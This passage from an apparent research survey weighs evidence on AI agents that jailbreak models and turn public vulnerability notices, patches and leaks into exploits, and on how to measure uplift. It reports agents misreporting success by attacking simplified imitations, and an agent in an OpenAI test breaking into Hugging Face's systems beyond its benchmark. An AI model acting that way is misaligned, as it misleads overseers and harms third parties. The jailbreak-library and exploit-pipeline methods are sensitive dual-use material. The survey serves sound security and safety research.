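| JailbreakSkill | 56.7% → 74.2% | 17.5 | 54.5% → 67.9% | 13.4 |
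| TAP | 62.8% → 75.1% | 12.3 | 39.8% → 51.1% | 11.3 |
| PAIR | 33.2% → 46.5% | 13.3 | 33.2% → 43.5% | 10.3 |
| ReNeLLM | 41.1% → 57.5% | 16.4 | 45.7% → 63.5% | 17.8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 26.5% → 52.5% | 26.0 | 17.9% → 39.7% | 21.8 |

TAP, PAIR and ReNeLLM don't build a library, yet they gained an average of 14.0 points on AdvBench and 13.1 on HarmBench. By that standard, one would expect most of JailbreakSkill's improvement from extra attempts alone. AutoDAN-Turbo gained the most, but its gain is hard to interpret because it stores strategies as it runs and started with a low score.

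There are two reasons not to dismiss the new skills entirely. First, the old library had little room for further gains, since trying all 16 original skills covered only about two points more than the ten-attempt run did across the eight models. Second, the success rate on AdvBench rose 48.6 points on GPT-5.4, from 13.9% to 62.5%, while no rival gained more than 16.2 points. On the other four models, though, JailbreakSkill gained 9.8 points on average, less than TAP's 13.2. The new skills seem to have helped on GPT-5.4 in particular, which is useful but falls short of steady improvement on every model.

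MemoAttack provides better evidence because its versions share the same limit of 80 attempts per request. Without its memory of earlier attacks, success on the 150 requests fell from 93.33% to 72.00%. The average number of attempts, counting failures as 80, rose from 16.59 to 40.72. When Zhang and colleagues ran the system on 400 requests in sequence, the average fell unevenly from 19.74 attempts for the first 50 requests to 10.92 for the last 50.

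Filling the memory beforehand cost 1,145 attempts. At a saving of about 24 attempts per request, that cost would pay for itself after roughly 47 requests:

1,145 ÷ (40.72 − 16.59) ≈ 47

The memory is worth building for someone who attacks the same model many times, but not for someone with only a handful of requests. The later requests came from the same benchmark as the earlier ones. The team did not test whether a memory built on one model helps against another, nor did they test the strongest closed models.

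Other systems show the same pattern. When Zhou and colleagues removed AutoRedTeamer's memory of which attacks had worked, its success rate in 2025 tests on GPT-4o fell from 69% to 43%, even though it used more queries. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes a prompt-injection system with two kinds of memory, a long-term library of strategies and a record of recent attempts on the same dataset. Removing either one made attacks less successful, but attacks still worked better with one than with neither.

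Memory helps with ordinary software too. *Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that finds and exploits flaws in programs and keeps lessons from its own runs. Without that memory, its success rate fell from 59.1% to 50.0% on one exploitation benchmark, from 60.0% to 40.0% on another, and from 31.5% to 22.6% on a third, CyberGym. On CyberGym, a fixed memory of material selected from security databases and human experts helped early on, but performance soon levelled off. With a growing memory, success kept trending upwards, even when the memory started empty.

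This is some of the clearest evidence that agents improve with use, but very little of it concerns learning from papers. MemoAttack and Co-RedTeam learn mainly from the results of their own attacks. AutoRedTeamer does read papers, but the memory in its experiment recorded which attacks had worked in practice.

### Choosing from a larger library

A bigger library also gives an agent more ways to waste an attempt. Much of what these agents gain from experience is knowing which attack to try first. In the AutoRedTeamer experiment, attacks picked at random from the library succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 43% when the agent chose them without a memory. JailbreakSkill lost 8.1 points on AdvBench and 7.4 on HarmBench when it tried its skills in random order. Random selection from MemoAttack's memory scored 78.67%, less than seven points better than having no memory.

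Old entries can also make a collection less effective. Zhang and colleagues argue that an unmanaged collection fills up with redundant and outdated attacks, and that a lucky success is hard to tell from a reliable method. MemoAttack admits new entries provisionally and retires those that stop working. Without these steps, its success rate fell by 11.33 points. A public archive that only adds entries would presumably have the same problem.

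Systems differ in how strictly they test new material before keeping it. JailbreakSkill keeps a new skill if it solves at least one previously unsolved request, which is an easy test to pass. A skill with a 1% chance of success on each of 100 unsolved requests would pass about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). RedEvoAgent, which keeps a single written guide to choosing among seven attack tools, is stricter. It accepts a revision only if the revised guide does better on a separate set of cases. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (*RedEvoAgent*, 2026) worry that an agent that often uses one tool will see it in many successful runs and favour it even more, although a different tool produced the successes. Their system therefore credits only the tool used immediately before a success.

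### Storing explanations instead of attacks

AHA's records of why attacks worked are more general than templates. Each record includes the condition the attack needed and the evidence that would disprove the explanation. An entry counts only after it has at least three confirmations, and enough confirmations relative to refutations. Mao and colleagues collected 117 such explanations from AHA's own attacks on two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each tested with three models.

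AHA tested its collection by freezing it and allowing one attack on each new case, with no retries or feedback. This avoids the unequal numbers of attempts that complicate JailbreakSkill's results. AHA succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the strongest rival. It had also used fewer queries than any rival while building its collection.

In the same experiments, AHA had a smaller lead over the published attacks that come with the benchmarks. Replaying those attacks succeeded 37.0% of the time on average, which was ten points below AHA but better than every rival. In one of the three scenarios, they did slightly better than AHA. They had the advantage of being written for those particular cases, but they are also the kind of material that a paper-reading agent would collect.

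AHA also used stronger models than its rivals did to find and write its attacks. Mao and colleagues reran it with the rivals' model, Qwen-3.7-Max, against one target model. Averaged over the three scenarios, its lead over the best rival in that comparison fell from 16.4 points to 8.0. The explanations still seem to help, but about half of AHA's lead on that target came from the stronger models. The rerun left out the rival with the best overall average because that system did not use Qwen.

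The collection worked fairly well on models it had not come from. In one scenario, explanations learned on one model achieved 88% of the success rate of explanations learned on the target itself. However, success during collection was a poor predictor of later usefulness. In one setting, removing the component that reviewed the collection lowered the success rate during discovery only from 74.00% to 72.46%, but it lowered success on new cases by 17.78 points.

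Knowing why an attack works also helps defenders. Mao and colleagues wrote one patch for each family of weaknesses, aimed at the condition the attacks depended on. In one scenario, the patches lowered the attack success rate by 41.11 points, to about 35%, which was 14.44 points lower than with the best general-purpose defence. The test replayed existing attacks, so it doesn't show how well the patches would work against an attacker who knew about them and adapted.

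## Software vulnerabilities: from public notice to working exploit

A jailbreak paper describes an attack, whereas a public notice about a software flaw mainly tells administrators what to update. The notice may name the program, the affected versions and the general type of weakness without explaining how to exploit it. *CVE-Genie* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of the CVE records from June 2024 to May 2025 gave no proof of concept or other exploit details. Someone still had to turn that public information into an exploit that works on a running system.

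The effort needed to turn a public notice into a working exploit gave some protection to people who were slow to install updates. Ullah and colleagues cite a 2018 project in which 43 people spent 3,600 hours reproducing 368 published flaws, or almost ten hours per flaw. Agents can now do similar work on some flaws in minutes, though mostly under conditions that favour them.

### What a description was worth in 2024

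*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known measurement of how often an agent can turn a public notice into a working exploit. A one-day vulnerability is a flaw that is already public but that the owner of a particular system hasn't yet fixed. The researchers rebuilt 15 such flaws in open-source software inside a sandbox. Their agent was GPT-4 with a web browser, a command line, web search and a few other tools, connected by 91 lines of code. It exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when given their CVE descriptions, and one (7%) without them.

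The 87% counts a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts worked. A single attempt succeeded 40% of the time and cost $3.52 on average, which gives a cost per exploit of

$3.52 ÷ 0.40 = $8.80

For comparison, the group estimated $25 for a human expert, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour.

The descriptions clearly helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain because only 15 flaws were tested. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 62% to 96% with the descriptions and 1% to 30% without them. Memorised solutions probably don't explain the result, because the agent exploited nine of the 11 flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended. But the agent could also search the web, so the description may not have been its only source.

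Identifying a flaw was usually not enough for the GPT-4 agent to exploit it. Without the descriptions, the agent still identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases, but it could exploit only one of the five.

### What has changed since

Fang and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and eight open models, none of which exploited any of the flaws. Open models have become much better since then. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how far they trail the best closed models on cyber tasks. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

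Agents also depend less on published descriptions of flaws. In a follow-up to the 2024 study, covered in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), teams of agents that passed messages to one another exploited flaws with no published description. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models internally without their usual safeguards. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), an agent trying to solve a benchmark during these tests exploited a previously unknown flaw and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

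That benchmark, ExploitGym, tests whether agents can turn known flaws into working exploits. It has 898 cases, according to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026; not the He group behind Co-RedTeam), which reviews 81 papers on agents that carry out simulated attacks. CyberGym, an older benchmark from some of the researchers behind ExploitGym, has 1,507 cases from 188 software projects. In 2025 the best agent succeeded on 17.9% of CyberGym's cases at Level 1, on a difficulty scale from 0 to 3. This suggests that the 15 hand-picked flaws in the 2024 study were a poor guide to how often agents succeed in general. It doesn't mean that agents got worse, because the tasks in the two studies differ.

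### Rebuilding published flaws at scale

CVE-Genie, which Ullah and colleagues presented at the CCS security conference in November 2026, turns a CVE record into a tested exploit. It first collects the program's source code, the description of the flaw, the fix and any advisories. One agent condenses this material into notes. Other agents then rebuild the vulnerable version of the program in an isolated virtual machine, and write an exploit and a program that checks whether the exploit works. Reviewing agents look for mistakes at each of these stages.

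The team ran the system up to three times on 841 flaws published between June 2024 and May 2025, all in software with public source code. It reproduced 428 of them, or 51%, across 267 projects and 22 programming languages. The average cost was $2.77 per flaw. If that average includes the failures, each working exploit cost about twice as much:

841 × $2.77 ÷ 428 ≈ $5.44

In earlier trials, a successful reproduction took about 18 minutes on average.

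Checking whether exploits worked was a large part of the design, because agents often reported successes they hadn't achieved. When a program was hard to install, for example, some agents built a simplified imitation and attacked that instead. The reviewing agents look for such shortcuts. The checking program then runs the exploit and releases a hidden string of text only if it detects an effect specific to the flaw, such as a particular kind of crash.

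Ullah and colleagues also checked a random sample of 50 reported successes and 50 reported failures by hand. All 50 successes were genuine, which makes a false success rate above about 6% unlikely. Twelve of the failures were working exploits that the system had wrongly rejected. If the same share holds for all 413 failures, the system produced about 99 more working exploits than it counted, and its true success rate was about 63%. That estimate has a wide margin of error because it is based on only 50 failures, but the published 51% is probably too low.

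The team also tested how much each kind of public information contributes. They took 15 flaws that CVE-Genie could reliably reproduce with complete information, removed part of that information and allowed three runs per flaw.

| Information available | Flaws reproduced |
|---|---|
| Complete record | 15 of 15 |
| No advisory or proof of concept | 11 of 15 |
| No fix | 10 of 15 |
| Description only | 9 of 15 |

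The differences between the last three rows are too small to rank the kinds of information. But a description alone was often enough, at least for flaws that were already easy for the system.

In the full experiment, 49% of all the flaws had no public proof of concept, and neither did 46% of the flaws on which CVE-Genie succeeded. These figures imply a success rate of about 54% for flaws with a proof of concept and 48% for flaws without one. On average, then, a proof of concept added surprisingly little, although flaws with one may differ in other ways. The gap also varied widely between types of flaw. For flaws that let an attacker bypass a login, CVE-Genie succeeded every time with a proof of concept and 36% of the time without one. The case for withholding proofs of concept therefore seems to depend a good deal on the type of flaw.

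Reproducing a flaw still falls far short of attacking a live system. Many of the successful reproductions only crash a program or slow it down, and nobody was defending the virtual machine. The system also did poorly on some kinds of software, reproducing 18% of flaws in desktop applications and 29% in mobile software. Defences can make a large difference. In PACEbench, a 2025 test that He and colleagues describe, every agent scored zero on tasks where a firewall protected the web application.

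Other features of the experiment make current agents look weaker than they are. CVE-Genie used OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which are now old, and it stopped each run after $5 or 45 minutes. In almost half of the failures, 198 of 413, all three runs reached one of these limits. With better models or larger budgets, CVE-Genie would presumably succeed in some of those cases.

Much of the difficulty also came from rebuilding the vulnerable software. When the team gave the whole job to a single agent with the same tools, it reproduced none of the 15 easy flaws. Fang and colleagues' single GPT-4 agent had exploited 13 of 15 in 2024, but they had set up the vulnerable systems themselves, so the agent only had to attack them. An attacker's target is also already running, although a careful attacker would still want a private copy to practise on.

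CVE-Genie stores every exploit it produces, along with the checking program and a copy of the virtual machine. This collection is large, but it differs from the jailbreak libraries because success with one flaw doesn't help with the next. Each exploit is written for one flaw in certain versions of one program, and each run starts from a clean machine.

### When the fix reveals the flaw

The fix may be the most useful public document for an attacker, because it shows which code the developers thought they had to change. In open-source projects, a fix is often published before it reaches users' machines, and the time between the two is called the patch gap. During this gap, the flaw is effectively public and almost all users are still exposed.

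*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether an open model could exploit the gap in the Firefox browser. The group used GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai with weights that anyone can download and run. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had announced it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

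The team tried to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. For each Firefox version, they gave GLM 5.3 up to 48 hours to find an exploit, using only the information available when that version came out. To succeed, the model had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, with the visitor only opening the page. It did this for all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

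Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, or more than $16,000 for each of six versions. The total includes preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker starting from nothing would face some of these set-up costs, but one who had already paid them could attack each new version for about $1,000.

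Published fixes alone were also not enough to attack the most recent versions. All of those attacks combined a flaw from the patch gap with a separate, unpublished flaw that got the model past Firefox's other protections. The team reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the October 27 release of Firefox. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder in future. Besides reading fixes, the model had to diagnose crashes, abandon failed approaches and assemble several stages into one attack. The six successes aren't independent results, because one unpublished flaw may have made several of them possible.

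Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser all failed, although the team spent about $100,000 on those too. Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or stronger open models might succeed. Still, the failure shows that a browser's defences can hold against a model that beats another browser six times out of six.

The model's safeguards never interfered. The team presented the work as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other provider blocked it. Ament and colleagues say their actions otherwise looked exactly like a real attacker's. They take no position on whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall, and the experiment couldn't settle this because it measured only the attacker's side.

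Closed-source software offers some protection because outsiders can't read the fix directly, but that protection is getting weaker. Ament and colleagues note that Anthropic's Mythos model has already reconstructed fixes from compiled Windows code, though they haven't tested whether open models can do the same.

### A rumour and a leak

An agent might need even less than a description or a fix to write an exploit. In August 2026 the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy received a private report of a flaw in a web library for the OCaml programming language. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026), he describes pointing an agent at the affected code and telling it only the general kind of problem to look for. Anthropic's Claude Fable refused the task on security grounds. The open model DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related problems, and the agent then wrote an exploit for a local test server in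 under a minute.

Madhavapeddy later posted the fix publicly for other programmers to review. About ten minutes after that, Madhavapeddy's website began to receive probes that matched the flaw. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated systems were watching public code for fixes. The timing makes this plausible but does not prove it, because scanners constantly send similar requests to public servers.

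"Rumour" also slightly understates what the agent knew. Its hints about which code to examine and what kind of flaw to look for came from someone who had read the full report. A real rumour might be vaguer or wrong. Still, the result differs greatly from the 2024 experiment, where the agent usually couldn't exploit a flaw even after identifying it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes the programmer Simon Willison's comment that this speed appears incompatible with the usual practice of keeping new flaws secret until a fix is ready.

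Madhavapeddy supports the wider argument with figures on real attacks. In 2018–19, the first exploitation came about 63 days after the fix on average, and it now comes seven days before. This change isn't evidence that attackers learn faster from public notices, because an attacker who strikes before the fix exists must have learned of the flaw in some other way. Madhavapeddy also mentions two more relevant cases. The first attack attempt came nine hours after the advisory for one flaw, with no public proof of concept, and 20 hours after the advisory for another.

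A much larger test came two months later, after researchers found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that word of the flaws leaked one day before the planned announcement and fixes. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that proofs of concept were already appearing when the fixes arrived on October 21. Attackers therefore had the leak, the fixes and proofs of concept almost at once.

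The leak can't account for the first attack attempt. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the attempt to October 17, four days before the fixes, and *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded it. Somebody had either found a flaw independently or heard about it privately.

Attempts to exploit the flaws multiplied after the fixes came out. By the morning of October 26, one research laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 malicious requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Of those addresses, 171 had gone beyond probing to send attack code. No mass exploitation had been reported by that afternoon. The confirmed successes were 35 break-ins on a researcher's decoy servers, which the researcher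 had set up to favour the attacker. The security firm Palo Alto Networks had linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, but it withdrew the statement two days later.

### Weighing the two episodes

These episodes seem to conflict because they involve different situations. Madhavapeddy timed how quickly an agent could exploit one flaw on one test server, while the PHP reports concern attacks on servers with many different versions, settings and protections. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs told SC Media UK that many attempts, a working exploit on a specific server and successful mass exploitation are three different things. The OCaml episode produced a working exploit on a specific server, as did the PHP attacks on the decoy servers.

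The PHP case is better evidence of what happens in practice after a leak. The flaws were valuable to attackers and the security industry was studying them with AI tools, yet five days of public information led to no known mass attack. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that any rumour now leads almost immediately to widespread break-ins.

Agents may still have been able to exploit the flaws reliably. The security firm Trail of Bits had built an unreleased exploit by October 25, and its chief executive says the exploit works on standard configurations under realistic conditions. Defenders also reacted unusually strongly. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide, which must have removed many targets, although InfoQ reports that operators had trouble working out whether they used PHP and whether the update had reached them. A less famous flaw would not get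 that response. Successful attackers, criminal or state, may also have kept quiet, and October 26 is early to judge the outcome.

The difficulty of the flaw probably explains much of the difference. An agent exploited the OCaml flaw in under a minute, while GLM 5.3 needed at least 12 hours for Firefox and never succeeded against Chrome. For easy flaws in small projects, a vague hint now seems to be nearly as dangerous as a full description. For hard flaws in widely used software, an attacker still has a lot of work to do after learning that the flaw exists, which gives defenders time to respond if they notice and act quickly.

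### Competition write-ups and knowledge in the weights

An agent doesn't have to look up attack knowledge that its model learned in training. One source of this knowledge is capture-the-flag competitions, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to recover a hidden string of text called the flag. Players often publish step-by-step write-ups of their solutions afterwards. These write-ups are more useful for teaching than CVE records because they describe how somebody got from a weakness to a working attack.

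Cipher, a 2024 system described by He and colleagues, uses a small model trained on 300 write-ups from the security training site Hack The Box. (It is unrelated to the CIPHER that converts attacks on image generators.) The model has 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, yet it matched Llama-3-70B, a general model ten times its size. This suggests that a few hundred good explanations can make up for a model's smaller size on a narrow task.

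Developers also train agents on competition platforms. Because a computer can check whether an agent has found the flag, developers can let a model attempt challenges repeatedly and reinforce whatever works, a method called reinforcement learning. He et al. see this as a shift from imitating experts to learning from results, and report that such agents can discover undocumented strategies. Public write-ups may therefore matter mostly at the start, to get a model good enough to learn from its own attempts.

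Other agents consult published material while they work. PentestAgent, for example, looks up vulnerability records online, and it succeeded on 74.2% of a 67-target benchmark. Such lookups keep an agent's knowledge current, but *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) found that false public reports can mislead security agents, especially when they have no independent way to check a claim.

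Attack knowledge is easier to oversee in a library than in a model's weights. The owner of a library can list its entries, trace where each came from and delete the dangerous ones. Knowledge in the weights has no separate entries, so nobody can reliably tell which write-up contributed to an attack, and removing one lesson is much harder than deleting a file. Restricting access to a library also does little if the model already knows the attacks in it. Such prior knowledge may also explain why Paper2Skill's packages sometimes worked even when their source text didn't describe the attack.

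Knowledge from training also makes agents harder to test. A model trained on the write-up for a challenge can repeat the solution without being able to solve a new one. He and colleagues cite CTFusion, a 2026 benchmark whose developers detected 71 cases of memorised solutions and found that success fell by 29% after they removed them. High scores on old competition problems may therefore be weak evidence of what an agent can do with a newly disclosed flaw.

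## Uplift: what the term means and what has been measured

An agent that succeeds with the help of a library might have managed without it. Uplift is what a person or agent can do with a tool beyond what they could do with the best alternative already available. If *s* is the success rate on some set of tasks,

uplift = *s*(with the tool) − *s*(with the best alternative)

Measuring how often an agent succeeds with the tool is fairly easy. Choosing the alternative to compare it with is harder, and that choice can turn a large uplift into a negligible one. Suppose an agent with a library succeeds on 75% of some tasks. The figures in this table are also invented.

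| Alternative to the library | Success rate | Uplift from the library (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack material | 20% | 55 |
| The papers alone | 50% | 25 |
| The papers and their code | 70% | 5 |
| A stronger model without a library | 73% | 2 |

Comparing results with the library to results with no supplied attack knowledge tests whether such knowledge helps at all. But attackers can read papers too, so in this example the library itself adds at most 25 points, and only 5 if the papers came with code. Attackers can also switch models, and a newer model may do without a library what an older one could do only with one.

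The papers' code can noticeably change the baseline, as it did for Jailbreak Foundry's converter. The best alternative also depends on the attacker, since research code is of little use to someone who can't get it to run.

Some safety policies don't use a baseline. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. This seems a sensible trigger for safeguards, but it measures what a model can do, so it doesn't show how much a model above the threshold would gain from a library, which might be a lot or nothing.

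### Who gains, and what they gain

A working template could give a novice abilities they lack. An expert can often rebuild the attack from the paper, so the template mainly saves time. When an agent works unattended, the skill of the person who started it matters much less, and the question is whether the agent does better with the library than without it.

Uplift can be a gain in speed, cost, scale (how many targets one person can attack) or new capability. A success rate can miss most of this. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, so the newer GPT-6.2 Astra showed no improvement in success rate. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a news account of the test, gives its median cost per success as about $168, which is 61% less than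 the $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, which suggests a difference in capability. However, Thesis9 reports AISI's caveat that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. A test with fixed limits on time and tokens can't fully distinguish tasks a model can't do from tasks it could do with more of either.

### Agents with and without stored knowledge

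The most direct evidence comes from experiments that run the same agent with and without some resource.

| Experiment | With | Without | Gain in success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 agent on 15 software flaws | CVE description | No description | 80 |
| AutoRedTeamer | Memory of which attacks had worked | No memory | 26 |
| MemoAttack | Memory of earlier attacks | No memory | 21 |
| Jailbreak Foundry | Paper and code | Paper alone | 20 |
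| Co-RedTeam | Lessons from its own runs | No lessons | 9 to 20 |

These gains come from different tasks, so they don't show which resource helps most. None of the experiments compares a library made from papers with the papers themselves.

The three memory experiments probably overstate uplift. Each removes a part from a system that its developers designed around that part, and what remains isn't necessarily the best alternative. Comparing JailbreakSkill with TAP, which has no library, was a harder test, and JailbreakSkill had a clear lead on only one of two benchmarks. The systems and targets differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that a good method without a library can make up much of the difference.

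*Claudini*'s agents also did better with a full library, but they received working implementations with test results. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what they could have done with the papers.

Stored knowledge probably does help agents, then, but the benefit shrinks when the alternative is good.

### Trials with people

A gain for agents may not carry over to people, who have to understand a tool's output and act on it. The trials so far have tested general AI assistance, and none gave participants a library of attacks.

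The UK's AISI commissioned a randomised controlled trial from the research organisation RAND to test whether AI helps lower-skilled attackers. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 157 people attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. Only half the participants had AI tools.

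The trial found no statistically significant uplift. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) adds that participants generally struggled even with AI and almost never solved the harder challenges.

This doesn't mean that the uplift was zero. Suppose each person had produced a single pass or fail, with about 78 people in each group and a success rate near 50%. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would be

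1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 78) ≈ 16 percentage points

The actual margin of error depends on how RAND scored the challenges. It could be smaller if each person contributed several results, and it would be larger within a single skill level. Still, a trial of this size could easily miss an uplift of ten points. The hardest challenges provide even less evidence about differences, because there were hardly any successes to compare.

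The result is also out of date. Sperisen and colleagues then compared AI agents with humans, and concluded that AI as of April 2026 makes offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than 2025 models did, even to people without special expertise. This is compatible with the first trial, because a novice using a chatbot has to understand and carry out its advice, whereas an agent can do most of that work itself. But comparing agents with humans doesn't directly measure how well novices would do with those agents, because novices would still have to choose a target, set the agent up and notice when it was wrong.

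Skilled people may gain more than novices from the same tools. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day competition with 36 challenges. Hack The Box, a training company, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Experienced teams had sizeable productivity gains, while less skilled teams had weaker results. The teams that used AI may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomised trial. The results fit the idea that users need some expertise to recognise bad advice.

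Competition scores also don't show whether the model or the person steering it deserves credit for a captured flag, according to *AI In Cybersecurity Education (2026)*, a study of a competition in which people used language models.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed a single novice, an undergraduate who is also one of the paper's two authors, for almost a year. The student had about six years of experience in systems engineering but had never taken part in a hacking competition. The student used CAI, an open-source agent framework, to attempt five challenges from the previous year's Austria Cybersecurity Challenge. For comparison, the study surveyed 29 people who had tried that year's challenges.

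| Challenge | Survey respondents who solved it | Respondents' average time | Student's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner, program exploitation | 89% of 18 | 1.8 hours | 7 hours |
| Easy, web | 100% of 7 | 0.8 hours | 1 hour |
| Easy, miscellaneous | 100% of 10 | 2.3 hours | 1 hour |
| Medium, cryptography | 25% of 4 | 3.3 hours | Unsolved after 10 hours |
| Hard, reverse engineering | 50% of 4 | 7.7 hours | 4 hours |

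The student solved four of the five challenges and beat the average time on two of them. The slowest success was on the beginner challenge, where the framework could not use a debugging tool correctly and the student had to do part of the work by hand. On all five challenges, the student tried more strategies than the average respondent.

We can't work out the uplift from these results, because the student never attempted the challenges without the agent. Some of the comparison groups contain only four people, who reported their own times. Many respondents may also have used AI, since only 31% said they had no experience of integrating it into their work. Schachner and Wachter present the work as a single case and deliberately avoid significance tests. They also used mostly Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now very old. The student's account is more informative than the timings.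 The student described the main barrier as not knowing where to start, and said the agent helped by laying out possible approaches and breaking the problem into steps.

### What real attackers have done

Real-world cases show what attackers choose to do with AI, but they are weak evidence of uplift because nobody knows what the same attackers would have done without it.

In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that agentic threat activity had crossed "a significant threshold". Two months earlier, GTIG had said that it had not seen fully autonomous attack systems used against real targets. Riley (2026) describes the main case in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. On an exposed server, Google's analysts found an AI framework that looked for flaws by comparing web software before and after security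 patches, then wrote exploits and ran them with no human involved. The server also held data stolen from victims.

This resembles Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, but here the operator was a real attacker. Google's analysts think attackers may find it more efficient to use language models on patched flaws than to search for unknown ones. If so, most of the public material that attackers' agents read may be patches.

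Other cases point to gains in speed and scale. Attackers were exploiting two flaws in PaperCut's print management software before the flaws became public. After disclosure, researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Riley also reports that GreyNoise, a security firm, tracked a campaign four days after disclosure that hit hundreds of organisations and probably used language models to build its exploits. Since some attackers could already exploit the flaws, AI presumably let more attackers do so, and sooner. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes another case, in which attackers with AI agents planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details in less than six hours, including the initial break-in.

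Some attackers use agent frameworks that developers published for security testing. Riley mentions one used in an intrusion against the American aerospace sector and a customised version of another that scanned organisations across Asia. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) covers further intrusions of this kind. For now, though, unrestricted agents leave noisy traces that make them easier to detect.

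None of these cases shows a library built from research papers. The closest seems to be in Google's May 2026 report, which described attackers using specialised vulnerability datasets, according to Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling*. An agent could use such a dataset much as it would use a library, but the dataset contains known flaws rather than attacks converted from papers. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that attackers don't have such libraries, because investigators mostly see the attack itself, and a jailbreak from a library looks the same as one copied by hand.

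Researchers disagree about how much attackers gain from AI in general. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's group, told ITPro that we can assume all threat actors use AI and that "their operations have benefited". University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* describes a peer-reviewed study which found that criminals were experimenting with AI but, as far as the researchers could tell, got no real benefit from it in their own work. The study was due to appear at a workshop in June 2026, so it came before the autonomous framework and the PaperCut campaign. Google's analysts also study incidents in which AI left traces, so their sample favours attackers who got it to work. Both accounts could be right if a few capable groups benefit and most criminals don't, but that may be changing quickly.

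### Why a high success rate is not a measure of harm

The harm that an attack adds to the world depends on more than its success rate:

added harm ≈ attempts × success rate × share of successes that give the attacker something new × average damage from each of those

Suppose one jailbreak succeeds 90% of the time, but only 1% of its successes give attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Another succeeds 20% of the time, and half of its successes do. With the same number of attempts and the same average damage, the second adds about 11 times as much harm:

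(0.20 × 0.50) ÷ (0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 11

Jailbreak benchmarks don't measure whether an answer gives the attacker anything new. Some of their requests are for information that a search engine also supplies, and a judge may accept an answer that sounds harmful but is wrong or incomplete.

A correct answer from a model causes harm only if someone can use it. Biology offers a parallel, since language models have scored well on biology benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a physical laboratory. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the full series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet. The groups were roughly equal in size, so this is a difference of about one person. So few people completed the tasks that the trial can't rule out a modest effect, but access to models with good benchmark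 scores clearly didn't make most novices competent in the laboratory.

A low success rate isn't necessarily reassuring either. If attempts are cheap and independent, an attack that works 5% of the time has a 92% chance of working at least once in 50 attempts:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Real attempts are usually not independent, and a provider can block an account after the first few. Blocking the account would reduce the harm without changing the success rate per attempt.

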